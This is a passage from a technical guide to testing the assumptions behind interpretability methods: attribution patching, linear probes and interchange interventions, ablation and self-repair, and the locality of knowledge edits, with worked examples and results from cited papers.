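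In GR00T N1.7, the estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects and a rank correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, neither distinguishable from zero. Wulff and Cangelosi do not report how many layer-and-corruption pairs they used, but their p-values imply about 98 for GR00T N1.7 and 63 for π0.5. Small samples cannot explain a gap this wide. If the 63 pairs were independent, a measured correlation of 0.089 would be compatible with true correlations up to only about 0.33.

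Much of the error came from estimates with the wrong sign. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were between −0.05 and −0.35, at least about 38 times larger in magnitude. Someone using the estimates to choose which layers to patch exactly could easily have missed these four.

Wulff and Cangelosi then left out the reversed directions and recomputed. The rank correlation in π0.5 rose from 0.097 to 0.251 (p = 0.067), but the Pearson correlation rose only from 0.089 to 0.097. The improvement is modest, is based on about 54 remaining pairs, and came from removing a kind of corruption after seeing that it fitted badly. Removing it also narrows the domain to instructions without directions, where the estimate is still poor.

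The cause of the difference between the models is unknown. GR00T N1.7 brings in the instruction through separate attention layers, while π0.5's action module shares its attention with the vision-language model. But the models differ in many other ways, and Wulff and Cangelosi treat the influence of architecture as a hypothesis. They also suggest that non-linear steps accumulate between the early layers and the output, and that reversed directions may push some layers past a threshold or into a flat region. Accumulation fits the large errors in early layers. It fits less well with their observation that, for the other corruptions, the estimates were reasonable in early layers and increasingly too small in later ones. The squared-error metric is also non-linear, but both models share it, so it would not explain the difference on its own.

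### Running the test on a new model

A rough check needs almost no extra computation. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that replacing the residual stream at every position of one layer has the same effect as replacing the whole input, if the two prompts have the same length and line up. The forward passes on the two prompts already give this total effect. If the linear estimates for all positions in the layer add up to something very different, the output is not linear over a change of that size. The estimates may still be accurate for single heads, which make smaller changes. The sum can also match the total effect because errors in the individual estimates cancel.

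The proper test needs some exact effects:

1. Fix the model, the kind of corruption, the metric and the type of component, and compute the estimate for every component.
2. Sort the components by the absolute size of the estimate, cut the list into equal groups, and draw the same number at random from each.
3. Draw extra components from the groups with near-zero estimates, where misses hide.
4. Patch every sampled component exactly, on the same prompts, and plot exact effects against estimates.
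5. Compare magnitudes, using the slope of the plot, the typical error and the share of wrong signs. Compare ranks separately, using a rank correlation. In both, give the extra draws less weight so that they don't distort the overall figures.
6. Repeat for each kind of corruption and each type of component that the final claim will cover.

Magnitude and rank need separate checks because a correlation ignores constant factors. If every estimate were one tenth of the true effect, both the Pearson and the rank correlation would still be 1. The correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 therefore shows that the estimates are nearly proportional to the true effects, but not that they are the right size.

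Random sampling within groups also matters. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) randomly sampled neurons from each of eight equal groups and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They also patched the neurons with the largest estimates exactly. On Gemma-2-9B, this cut the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. Samples of 32 or 64 neurons per layer were enough for most of the improvement. When they calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

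A correction learned on one set of prompts may not carry over to others. Zhang and colleagues used a procedure that cut the error in estimates of average effects over many prompts by 75–79% on factual questions, but raised it by 52% in one model on the John-and-Mary task. In that case, they had taken the calibration measurements on components with large estimates, whose errors were not typical.

Near-zero estimates are the hardest to confirm. If 60 randomly drawn components with near-zero estimates all have small effects, the share of such components with large effects could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence, or 500 out of 10,000 neurons. Kramár and colleagues cover more components by patching random subsets of the low-scoring ones together. If patching a subset changes nothing, it probably contains no important component, unless its members' effects cancel out.

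If the ranks agree but the magnitudes don't, the auditor can still use the estimates to make a shortlist for exact patching. If some of the near-zero estimates turn out to have large effects, a shortlist could miss important components, so the auditor should patch everything exactly if that is feasible. If it isn't, integrated gradients with blended inputs is a reasonable next attempt, but it has to pass the same test. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found that even running ten-step integrated gradients separately for each head only reduced the error on the five most important heads from 52% to 41%. In GPT-2 on the John-and-Mary task, the error fell from 18% to 3%.

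### Weighing cost against risk

The estimate is often unnecessary for coarse components such as attention heads and MLP blocks. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 of these in total, so patching all of them on 100 prompts takes at most about 119,000 forward passes on short texts. The same models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so some estimate is hard to avoid at that level.

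The number of exact patches needed is hard to guess in advance. On Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the 14,336 neurons in a layer they had to patch, starting with the largest estimates, to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect. They had to patch 32 neurons for matching verbs to subjects, 2,416 for the John-and-Mary task and 5,664 for factual questions.

How much of this testing to do should depend on how the result will be used. Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and for that purpose it is easy to patch the top candidates exactly and discard the false ones. Missing a component is worse than including a false candidate, because nobody goes back to check the missed one. A safety argument that some part of a model plays no role in a behaviour relies entirely on near-zero estimates. In π0.5, that reasoning would have ruled out four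 layers that respond strongly to reversed directions.

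## Testing whether information is stored linearly

Attribution patching assumes that effects are linear, whereas linear probes assume that a network stores a property along fixed directions. The usual form of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), a score for claims that a network computes its answers by a particular algorithm, makes the same assumption as linear probes. A probe reads the stored information, while IIA edits it and checks what the network does next. Both can miss information stored in another form. More flexible ways of reading and editing may find it, but a flexible enough method succeeds almost anywhere, even in a network with random weights.

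### Swapping one variable between two inputs

IIA comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Roughly, the two must respond the same way to matching interventions.

Take "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". Call the first name A and the second B. The names appear in the order A, B, A, and the right answer is B, "Mary". If Mary were the giver, the order would be A, B, B and the answer A. One proposed algorithm first works out which of these two patterns the sentence has, then picks the name. Its intermediate variable is the pattern, and IIA tests whether the network has such a variable too:

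1. Choose a layer, a token position and a rotation that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates. Propose that the first k coordinates hold the pattern.
2. Run the network on a base sentence, such as the one above, and on a source sentence with other names and the pattern A, B, B.
3. Rotate both activations, overwrite the base's first k coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish the base run.
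4. Work out what the algorithm would answer if the base sentence had the source's pattern. Here that is "John".
5. Repeat for many new pairs. IIA is the share in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Write h_b and h_s for the two activations, R for the rotation, and P for the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The edited activation is

h′ = h_b + RᵀPR(h_s − h_b)

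A linear swap adds the part of the difference between the two activations that lies in a fixed subspace. This assumes that the same subspace carries the variable in every pair, and that it contains nothing else the network uses.

Researchers usually find the rotation R with distributed alignment search. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes this method as keeping the network and the algorithm fixed and training only the rotation, so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. Because the rotation is trained to increase the same match that IIA measures, some of a high score can come from the rotation rather than the network.

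The choice of pairs also affects the score. If half the sources have the same pattern as their base, a swap that does nothing scores an IIA of 50% in any network that solves the task, because the answer to those pairs shouldn't change. If the source used the same names as the base, replacing the whole activation would often pass, because the source's answer would be the right one. An auditor should therefore use different names and report the score separately for pairs where the answer should change.

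### Storage that linear scores miss

Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small recurrent networks to memorise and repeat a sequence of tokens. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a single state. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, always gave each token its own direction and encoded its position in the sequence as the magnitude along that direction. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because any direction cuts through several layers.

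A toy example shows how linear swaps can fail even when the information is fully recoverable. Suppose each of two symbols is +1 or −1, and the state is the first symbol plus a tenth of the second. The possible states are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. The sign of the state gives the first symbol, and subtracting that symbol leaves a tenth of the second, so both can be recovered. But from the lowest state to the highest, the second symbol runs −1, +1, −1, +1, so no single cut-off can separate its two values. A linear swap can't change the second symbol alone either, because the state has only one dimension and swapping along it replaces both symbols. A low IIA for the second symbol would therefore not show that the information is missing.

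Networks with 128 units or more gave each position its own linear subspace, so networks may use onion representations mainly when they lack room for separate subspaces. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Most of the searches have used linear tools, which makes this weaker evidence for linear storage than it seems.

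The Othello false alarm had a different cause. Discs were labelled by colour instead of by whether they belonged to the player to move. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when m = ct is +1. Multiplying by t gives c = mt, so a network that stores m along one direction contains the colour only as the product of m and t.

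The algebra also suggests a way to find such labels without a lucky guess. When black is to move, t is fixed and colour equals m, so a linear probe for black should work, and when white is to move, a probe with the opposite weights should work. If one probe is fitted to all the positions together, these opposite weights cancel. An auditor can instead split the data by each known context variable, such as whose turn it is, who is speaking or which language the text is in, and fit a separate linear probe to each part. If the separate probes are accurate but their weights point in opposite directions, the network probably stores the label multiplied by that variable.

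Circular features cause a third kind of false alarm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) cites evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Suppose day d, counting from Monday as 0, sits at (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7). A linear probe that predicts the number d explains at most 66% of its variance, because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle but six steps away on the number scale. A linear probe with one output per day can identify all seven, because a straight line can separate any one day from the rest. A linear probe can also detect "Saturday or Sunday", but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because a straight line can separate a group of days from the rest only if they are neighbours on the circle.

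Swaps have a similar problem. Overwriting only the first coordinate of Monday with Thursday's gives (−0.90, 0), exactly halfway between Thursday and Friday. Both coordinates must be overwritten to get Thursday. Geiger and colleagues describe the multi-dimensional features found in language models as linear because the subspace is flat. "Linear" and "one direction" are therefore separate assumptions and need separate rows in the ledger.

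### Why any map will do

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Any reversible map could re-express the activation, and a non-linear one could edit an onion. Sutter and colleagues prove that this freedom makes the score empty. If the map can take any reversible form, then for any algorithm and any network some map gives a perfect match, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
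- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random real-valued weights. The third can fail, because some language models have tokens that no activation can make the top choice, but such tokens seem to be rare.

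The proof builds the map as a lookup table. Since no two inputs share an activation, each activation identifies its input. There are countably many inputs and uncountably many real numbers, so the map can assign new coordinates that each identify the input on their own. The first coordinate then holds the pattern in the sense that anyone with the table could use it to look up the input and read off the pattern.

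After a swap, the first coordinate identifies the source sentence and the others identify the base sentence. Together they determine the algorithm's answer. No ordinary sentence produces this mixture, so the map can translate it back into any activation. The proof uses a map that translates it into an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. Because the map computes the pattern, the network can give the algorithm's answer without computing the pattern itself.

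Sutter and colleagues call the result the non-linear representation dilemma. A test restricted to linear maps can miss variables that are present, but allowing any map makes the test find ones that aren't there, and there is no principled way to choose an intermediate level of complexity.

### What random networks score

A lookup table that exists in theory might be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained reversible neural networks of increasing depth as flexible maps. They tested sentences like the John-and-Mary one on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. IIA reached 100% at every size when the models had random weights. Flexible maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, even though those models never learn the task.

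Random models don't meet the fifth condition, but in the proof's construction, that condition matters only when a sentence is paired with itself. Every other pair produces a new mixture, and the network's answer to the base sentence doesn't affect the score.

The 410-million-parameter model started to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage, even before training began. One-layer and two-layer maps became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The complexity of the simplest map that works therefore gives information about training, but the existence of a working map does not.

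Findings that linear maps seem to support can also disappear with flexible maps. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both the same or both different, linear maps found the variables for whether each pair is the same in the first two layers, but did much worse in the third. With flexible maps, the difference between layers vanished. It is unclear whether the third layer stores the variables non-linearly or the flexible map computes them itself. On a logic task, flexible maps scored almost perfectly for two rival algorithms in the same network, so the score could not distinguish between them.

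In the main tests, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. The most useful experiment for an auditor is the one in which Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model on names that the map had never seen. The flexible map failed on random weights, but on the trained model it still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well. The flexible map's earlier perfect score on random weights apparently depended on memorising names. This experiment covers one model and one task, but it suggests that the choice of test data can matter as much as the complexity of the map.

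Flexible maps can also fail because they are poorly trained. With one of five random seeds, the model had learned the task, but none of the maps Sutter and colleagues tried could align it, which they attributed to poor training of the map. In a run on the smallest model, the training loss stayed flat for thousands of steps and then fell suddenly, so stopping early would have produced a false alarm.

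### Linear maps can invent variables too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can produce false passes.

A hypothetical network chooses "are" when a coordinate n is positive and "is" otherwise. Another coordinate, g, is −1 when the subject is a man and +1 when it is a woman, but it does not affect the verb. All the subjects are singular, with n = −0.5. Rotating the axes by 45° gives a new coordinate, (g + n)/√2. Copying only this coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man moves the man's activation (g, n) from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), so the network continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The reverse swap moves the woman's activation from (1, −0.5) to (0, −1.5), and the verb stays "is". Anyone who looked only at these swaps would wrongly conclude that the network uses gender to choose the verb.

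The swap connects a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. *Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map can do this whenever both directions exist, each group of inputs is tightly clustered, and the groups are far enough apart. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers pure rotations.

The researchers found the gender effect in a real model, Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a small linear map on two coordinates. They then tested a variable that people had seriously proposed, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Llama-3.1-8B answers 91 to 27 + 64. Replacing its carry with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer to 81. The slightly more flexible map found this variable where rotations had failed, and the swaps worked.

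But removing the two dimensions involved barely affected the model's addition. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and 99.12% on average after removing two random dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't using those dimensions, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Plotting the two dimensions is a second check. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, unedited singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions where the model produces the matching verb form. For the carry, all the unedited sums lay in a region where the answer did not change, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. Both checks take little extra work once the map exists, and a high IIA without them is weak evidence that the network uses the variable.

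### What a linear readout is evidence of

Trying linear maps first still makes sense because a layer typically begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, which can extract a property stored along a direction in one step. If extracting a property takes an eight-layer map, the network might never perform that computation. Geiger and colleagues call linear decodability a decent heuristic for what later parts of a system can easily read.

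Information can be easy to read from a network without the network using it. The gender coordinate above is perfectly readable, and Kutluozen and colleagues obtained accurate linear readouts from untrained networks.

Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction on different grounds. They accept the theorem, and they accept that with unrestricted maps every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the maps do give control over the outputs. But they argue that not every such implementation explains the network, because a good explanation should predict how the system will behave on untested inputs. They cite work in which variables located by linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

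The experiment with unseen names fits this defence well, but it less clearly favours linear maps. The flexible map on the trained model also carried over to new names and scored better than the linear one, so generalisation may be a better filter than linearity. Geiger and colleagues also say the maps were hard to learn. This is true of one algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tested, which required the network to copy its first input and never scored much above 50%, but not of the random language models. Generalisation also doesn't rule out parasite features, which worked on held-out data.

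Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, give a different reason to use simple readouts, which is that flexible methods can damage what they measure. They studied networks trained to predict how physical systems evolve, and tested whether the activations contained quantities such as force and energy. For a network that had learned planetary orbits, the table gives the correlation between the predicted and true force on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

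| Method | Changes the network? | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | No | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on activations | No | 0.91 |
| Non-linear probe on activations | No | 0.88 |
| Retraining the last layer | Partly | 0.65 |
| Retraining the whole network | Yes | 0.05 |

Retraining produced a false alarm and weakened the network's encoding of the planet's speed and distance from the star, while leaving the encoding of mass intact. Gravitational force depends on that distance. The retraining data contained only one value for the star's mass, although the original training covered many, so better data might have done less damage. The 0.91 is probably slightly too high, since Internò and colleagues chose the layer by its results on the same 50 test sets.

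Simulated supernovae produced the opposite error. Every network predicted these explosions poorly, and a linear probe for total internal energy had an average error of 140%. Retraining the whole network cut the error to 18% and raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.71. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network learned to predict the energy during retraining. This is the most likely explanation, and training an untrained copy of the network in the same way would test it directly.

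The paper groups non-linear probes with retraining as methods that mislead, but its evidence is strong only against retraining, which changes the network while measuring it. The evidence against non-linear probes on frozen activations is much weaker. On orbits, the non-linear probe nearly matched the linear one. On supernovae, its error was still about 126%, so it didn't create a false pass. In the early layers of the orbit network, the non-linear probe did better than the linear probe, which caught up only in deeper layers. An auditor who had fitted linear probes only to an early layer would have missed the force.

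### Comparing curves instead of single scores

No level of map complexity is right in general, so the test is to try several and compare the trained network with an untrained one of the same design. For probes, the sequence might be a linear probe, a linear probe with added products of coordinates, a small neural network and a larger one. For IIA, the sequence might be the original units, a rotation, and reversible networks of one, two, four and eight layers. The weights of the network being studied stay frozen throughout.

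Write S_T(c) for the trained network's score with maps of complexity c, and S_U(c) for the untrained network's. The result to report is the gap

G(c) = S_T(c) − S_U(c)

for every c tried, with both curves plotted. A single best score hides the comparison, because at high complexity both curves can reach 100%. The gap can even be negative. In the two smallest Pythia models, flexible maps did worse after training than before it, possibly because the trained activations had come to vary in fewer directions.

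The comparison is fair only if both networks get the same number of examples, the same training time for the map and the same number of swapped coordinates, k. The test also needs to be run at several values of k, because larger values raised IIA in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues and a circular feature needs at least two coordinates. Repeating the training with several random seeds shows whether a low point on a curve comes from the network or from a failed training run. The test set should contain names, objects or numbers that the map has never seen, because if the data is split only by sentence, the map can score well by memorising the ones it saw in training.

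| Trained network | Untrained network | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High with a linear map | Low with a linear map | Training made the variable linearly accessible. For claims about use, remove the subspace and plot the unedited inputs |
| High only with complex maps | High with the same maps | The map may be doing the work, so the score supports no conclusion |
| High only with complex maps, including on unseen items | Low with the same maps | Possible non-linear storage, or a badly chosen label |
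| Low with every map | Low with every map | No sign of the variable yet. Check the labels, the layer, k and the training of the map |

In the third and fourth rows, the next step is to revisit the labels. Besides splitting the data by context, the auditor should try replacing absolute labels with relative ones ("the speaker's country" instead of "France"), a number that wraps around with its sine and cosine, and a broad category with its members. Each extra label is another chance to pass by luck, so the auditor should also test it on the untrained network and confirm any success on fresh data.

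If every attempt fails, an accurate conclusion lists the labels, layers and maps tried, and states that none of them did better on the trained network than on the untrained one. This is a narrower finding than "the model does not represent this".

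## Testing whether causes and effects stay local

A network can store information without using it, so researchers also remove or edit parts of the network and watch what changes. Conclusions from such experiments usually rest on one of three locality assumptions:

- Removing a component on its own shows how important it is.
- The place where researchers find a piece of information is also the place to change it.
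- An edit changes its target and nothing else.

Any of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold, so each needs its own row in the ledger. Scores for explanations of a model's input, such as heat maps over an image, depend on similar assumptions about words and pixels.

### When another component can do the same job

Suppose a network answers correctly whenever component A or component B works. We score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

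| Removed | Output | Effect of the removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | – |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

A and B each score zero when removed alone, the same as a component that does nothing. A circuit that omits every component that scores zero would omit both A and B, and could not do the task.

The opposite error occurs when the network needs both components. Removing either one then costs 1, so the separate effects add up to 2, although removing both also costs only 1. The interaction captures both cases:

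I(A, B) = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

It is 1 when either component is enough, −1 when the network needs both, and 0 when the effects add up.

Studying the intact network more closely does not always reveal backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-removal effects, and differ only once the main component is removed.

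GPT-2 small comes close to this on the John-and-Mary task. Three attention heads copy the right name to the output, and eight others are documented backups. The model normally prefers the right name by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three main heads changes that margin by only 0.28, but removing them together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects suggest.

This compensation, called self-repair, also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed a middle layer, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

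Repair is irregular, so it can change the ranking of components, whereas a uniform 70% repair would preserve it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models on ordinary text. For the same head, repair ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's own contribution on others, so removing a useful head sometimes improved the prediction.

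Rushing and Nanda still think that removing components can reveal circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and usually stay near the top of the ranking even when their scores fall a lot. That is reasonable for a search, but a low score doesn't show that a component plays no role, since it would also score low if other components compensated for its removal.

### Backups and counterweights

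Self-repair can appear even when no other component takes over the removed component's work. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that adds x to the score of the right answer, while a later component responds to the head by subtracting 0.7x, for a net gain of 0.3x. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x and the network appears to have repaired 70% of the damage.

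Removing a signal completely can't distinguish this counterweight from a backup that switches on, so Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed the signal gradually in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to their values for the opposite statement, and measured how much later components contributed at each step. A backup should do little until the signal falls below some level, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change.

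Most responses were close to linear. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the values in between fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). In GPT-2 small's John-and-Mary circuit, seven of the ten testable heads fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence that much self-repair already happens in the intact model. It doesn't show how common counterweights are in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth and falsehood. They also claim a linear relationship only within the signal's normal range.

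Removing a component shows an auditor what the model will do without it, including any self-repair. But when self-repair occurs, removal is a misleading measure of how much the component contributes to the intact model.

### What to put in a component's place

Some self-repair comes from the removal method itself. Removing a head usually makes the running total smaller, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges every other contribution. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, so its importance depends heavily on the experiment.

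The result depends on the replacement value, which is commonly zero, the component's average output, or its output on another prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that the rescaling amplified the remaining contributions on 100% of the relevant tokens when the replacement was zero, 98.75% when it was the average, and 90.66% when it was an output from other text. Zeros can change the size of the running total most, and Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding them.

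Ahmad and colleagues' scale makes the problem easy to see. Let a be a neuron's value on one statement, a′ its value on the opposite statement, and m the midpoint. Replacing a with v leaves a signal of

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

The normal value gives λ = 1, the midpoint gives 0 and the opposite statement's value gives −1. Suppose the neuron's value is 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false counterpart. Setting it to zero, which is meant to remove the signal, gives λ = −5 for the true statement and λ = 5 for the false one. This reverses the signal at five times its normal strength for the true statement and amplifies it fivefold for the false one. Setting the neuron to 5, the midpoint, would remove the signal from both.

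An auditor should therefore repeat important removals, replacing the component's output with at least its average and its outputs on several other prompts. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts because individual replacements gave very different results. If a component matters under one replacement but not another, the auditor should report both results.

### Removing groups

The compute needed to test every pair of components grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and testing pairs would still miss cases where any one of three components can perform the same function.

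Gong and colleagues' method needs far fewer runs. It removes a known set of important components, then also removes each remaining component in turn and records how much the first removal increased that component's effect. With three heads in the known set, testing the other 141 takes 284 runs per prompt. The method ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, gave about 40%, so the result depended on the loss of these particular heads rather than on damage in general.

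The method depends on having a good starting set. If the auditor has none, or wants to test a claim that everything outside a circuit is irrelevant, random groups are a better choice. Removing everything outside the circuit at once can miss large effects that cancel each other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring any subset of components that includes the important ones to reproduce the output. The paper uses an optimiser to search for the combination of full and partial removals that does the most damage.

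A practical version of the test has four steps:

1. Remove each component alone, with several replacement values.
2. Remove the most important components together, then each remaining component on top.
3. Remove random groups of the components that looked irrelevant, in several sizes.
4. Compare each group's effect with the sum of its members' separate effects, separately for each kind of input, since circuits can vary between inputs.

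A group effect much larger than the sum of its members' individual effects suggests that the members are redundant with one another. The auditor should then report the group's importance instead of scores for its members.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Causal tracing is a common way to find where a language model recalls a fact. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns. A large recovery means those activations carry information about the fact.

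Two well-known methods for editing facts in a model, ROME and MEMIT, edit layers chosen from average tracing results. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing individual facts shows where to edit them. For 652 facts known to GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there.

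The tracing effect was almost unrelated to ROME's success. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

That result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Averaged over all combinations of method and task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance, leaving 41.5% unexplained. Adding tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points.

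Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add, so an edit could store a given fact in many layers even if only some normally hold it. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where the model carries the information, which may not be where an edit works best.

Researchers also take a successful edit as proof that they found the part of the model responsible for a behavior. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using a method for making a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. The method uses probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then adds a fixed vector to the output of each. This simple edit worked much better on the chosen heads than on random ones.

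The advantage largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Random sets of 16 heads often produced answers as truthful and informative as the chosen set did, and about as good as those from training that was not restricted to particular heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads also matched the unrestricted result, though none of the five had high probe accuracy. The original advantage probably arose because the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to build the edit.

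Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence of where a behaviour is located. They studied only one model and one behaviour, and the chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, their counterexample shows that inferring location from a successful edit requires a control.

In later work on editing, Park and Jo (2026) treat tracing as a rough guide. Their paper, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studies models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing results both pointed to the last token of the subject and early-to-middle layers, but the best layers did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by measuring edit success directly.

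To test a claim that a behaviour is located in one part of a model, the auditor should make the same edit at randomly chosen parts of the same size, with the same amount of training at each. If 5 of 24 random attention heads work as well as the proposed one, the edit shows that the proposed head can control the behaviour, but not that the behaviour is located there.

### What an edit does to everything else

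A locality score, also called a specificity score, measures how well an edit leaves other knowledge unchanged. Suppose an edit changes a model's answer about Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model should still name the Illinois Institute as the employer of Mike, who also works there.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examine three common versions of the score:

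- Exact match checks whether every token of a reference answer is the edited model's top choice.
- Token accuracy counts the share of those tokens that are the top choice when the model receives the earlier tokens of the reference answer (teacher forcing).
- Candidate comparison checks whether the model still finds the old answer more likely than the edit's new answer.

An unedited model has perfect locality by definition, so it is an ideal test case for a locality metric. Liu and colleagues gave 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard editing dataset, to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Another model judged whether Llama's free-form answers agreed with the reference answers.

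| Score of the unedited model | Answers that agree (33%) | Answers that disagree (67%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Token accuracy | 40.6% | 37.6% |

The table shows three problems. In two-thirds of the questions, the model never gave the reference answer, so an edit had no knowledge of that answer to preserve. Even when the model agreed with the reference, it almost never used the expected wording, and exact match would count "MIT" as wrong if the reference spelled out the name. Token accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the model agreed with the reference. One reason is that some tokens are easy to guess from the rest of the answer, as "Institute of Technology" is likely after "Massachusetts" whatever the question was.

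Candidate comparison has the opposite weakness, because it detects only a shift towards one particular wrong answer. If the edited model now outputs Stanford as Mike's workplace, it still passes as long as it assigns Illinois a higher probability than Massachusetts. All three scores also turn a gradual change into right-or-wrong decisions.

Liu and colleagues then made 2,000 edits at once with MEMIT, and varied the strength of the penalty that protects other knowledge over a 10,000-fold range. On a second dataset, of counterfactual edits, exact match was 22.2% with the strongest protection and 23.0% with the weakest, while candidate comparison fell from 89.7% to 87.1%. Anyone relying on these scores would conclude that the protection hardly mattered. On ZsRE, exact match even rose from 0.2% before editing to as much as 5.2% afterwards, perhaps because the edits taught the model to answer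 in the dataset's short format.

Their proposal is to compare the edited model with the original and drop the reference answers. One measure is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the first token after the question. The other is top-k overlap, the share of the k most likely tokens that both models have in common:

overlap = |S_k(before) ∩ S_k(after)| / k

An unedited model scores 100% automatically. On the counterfactual edits, weakening the protection reduced the top-1 overlap from 95.4% to 74.1%. The new measures also ranked ten editing methods more consistently across the two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for top-1 overlap compared with 0.28 for exact match.

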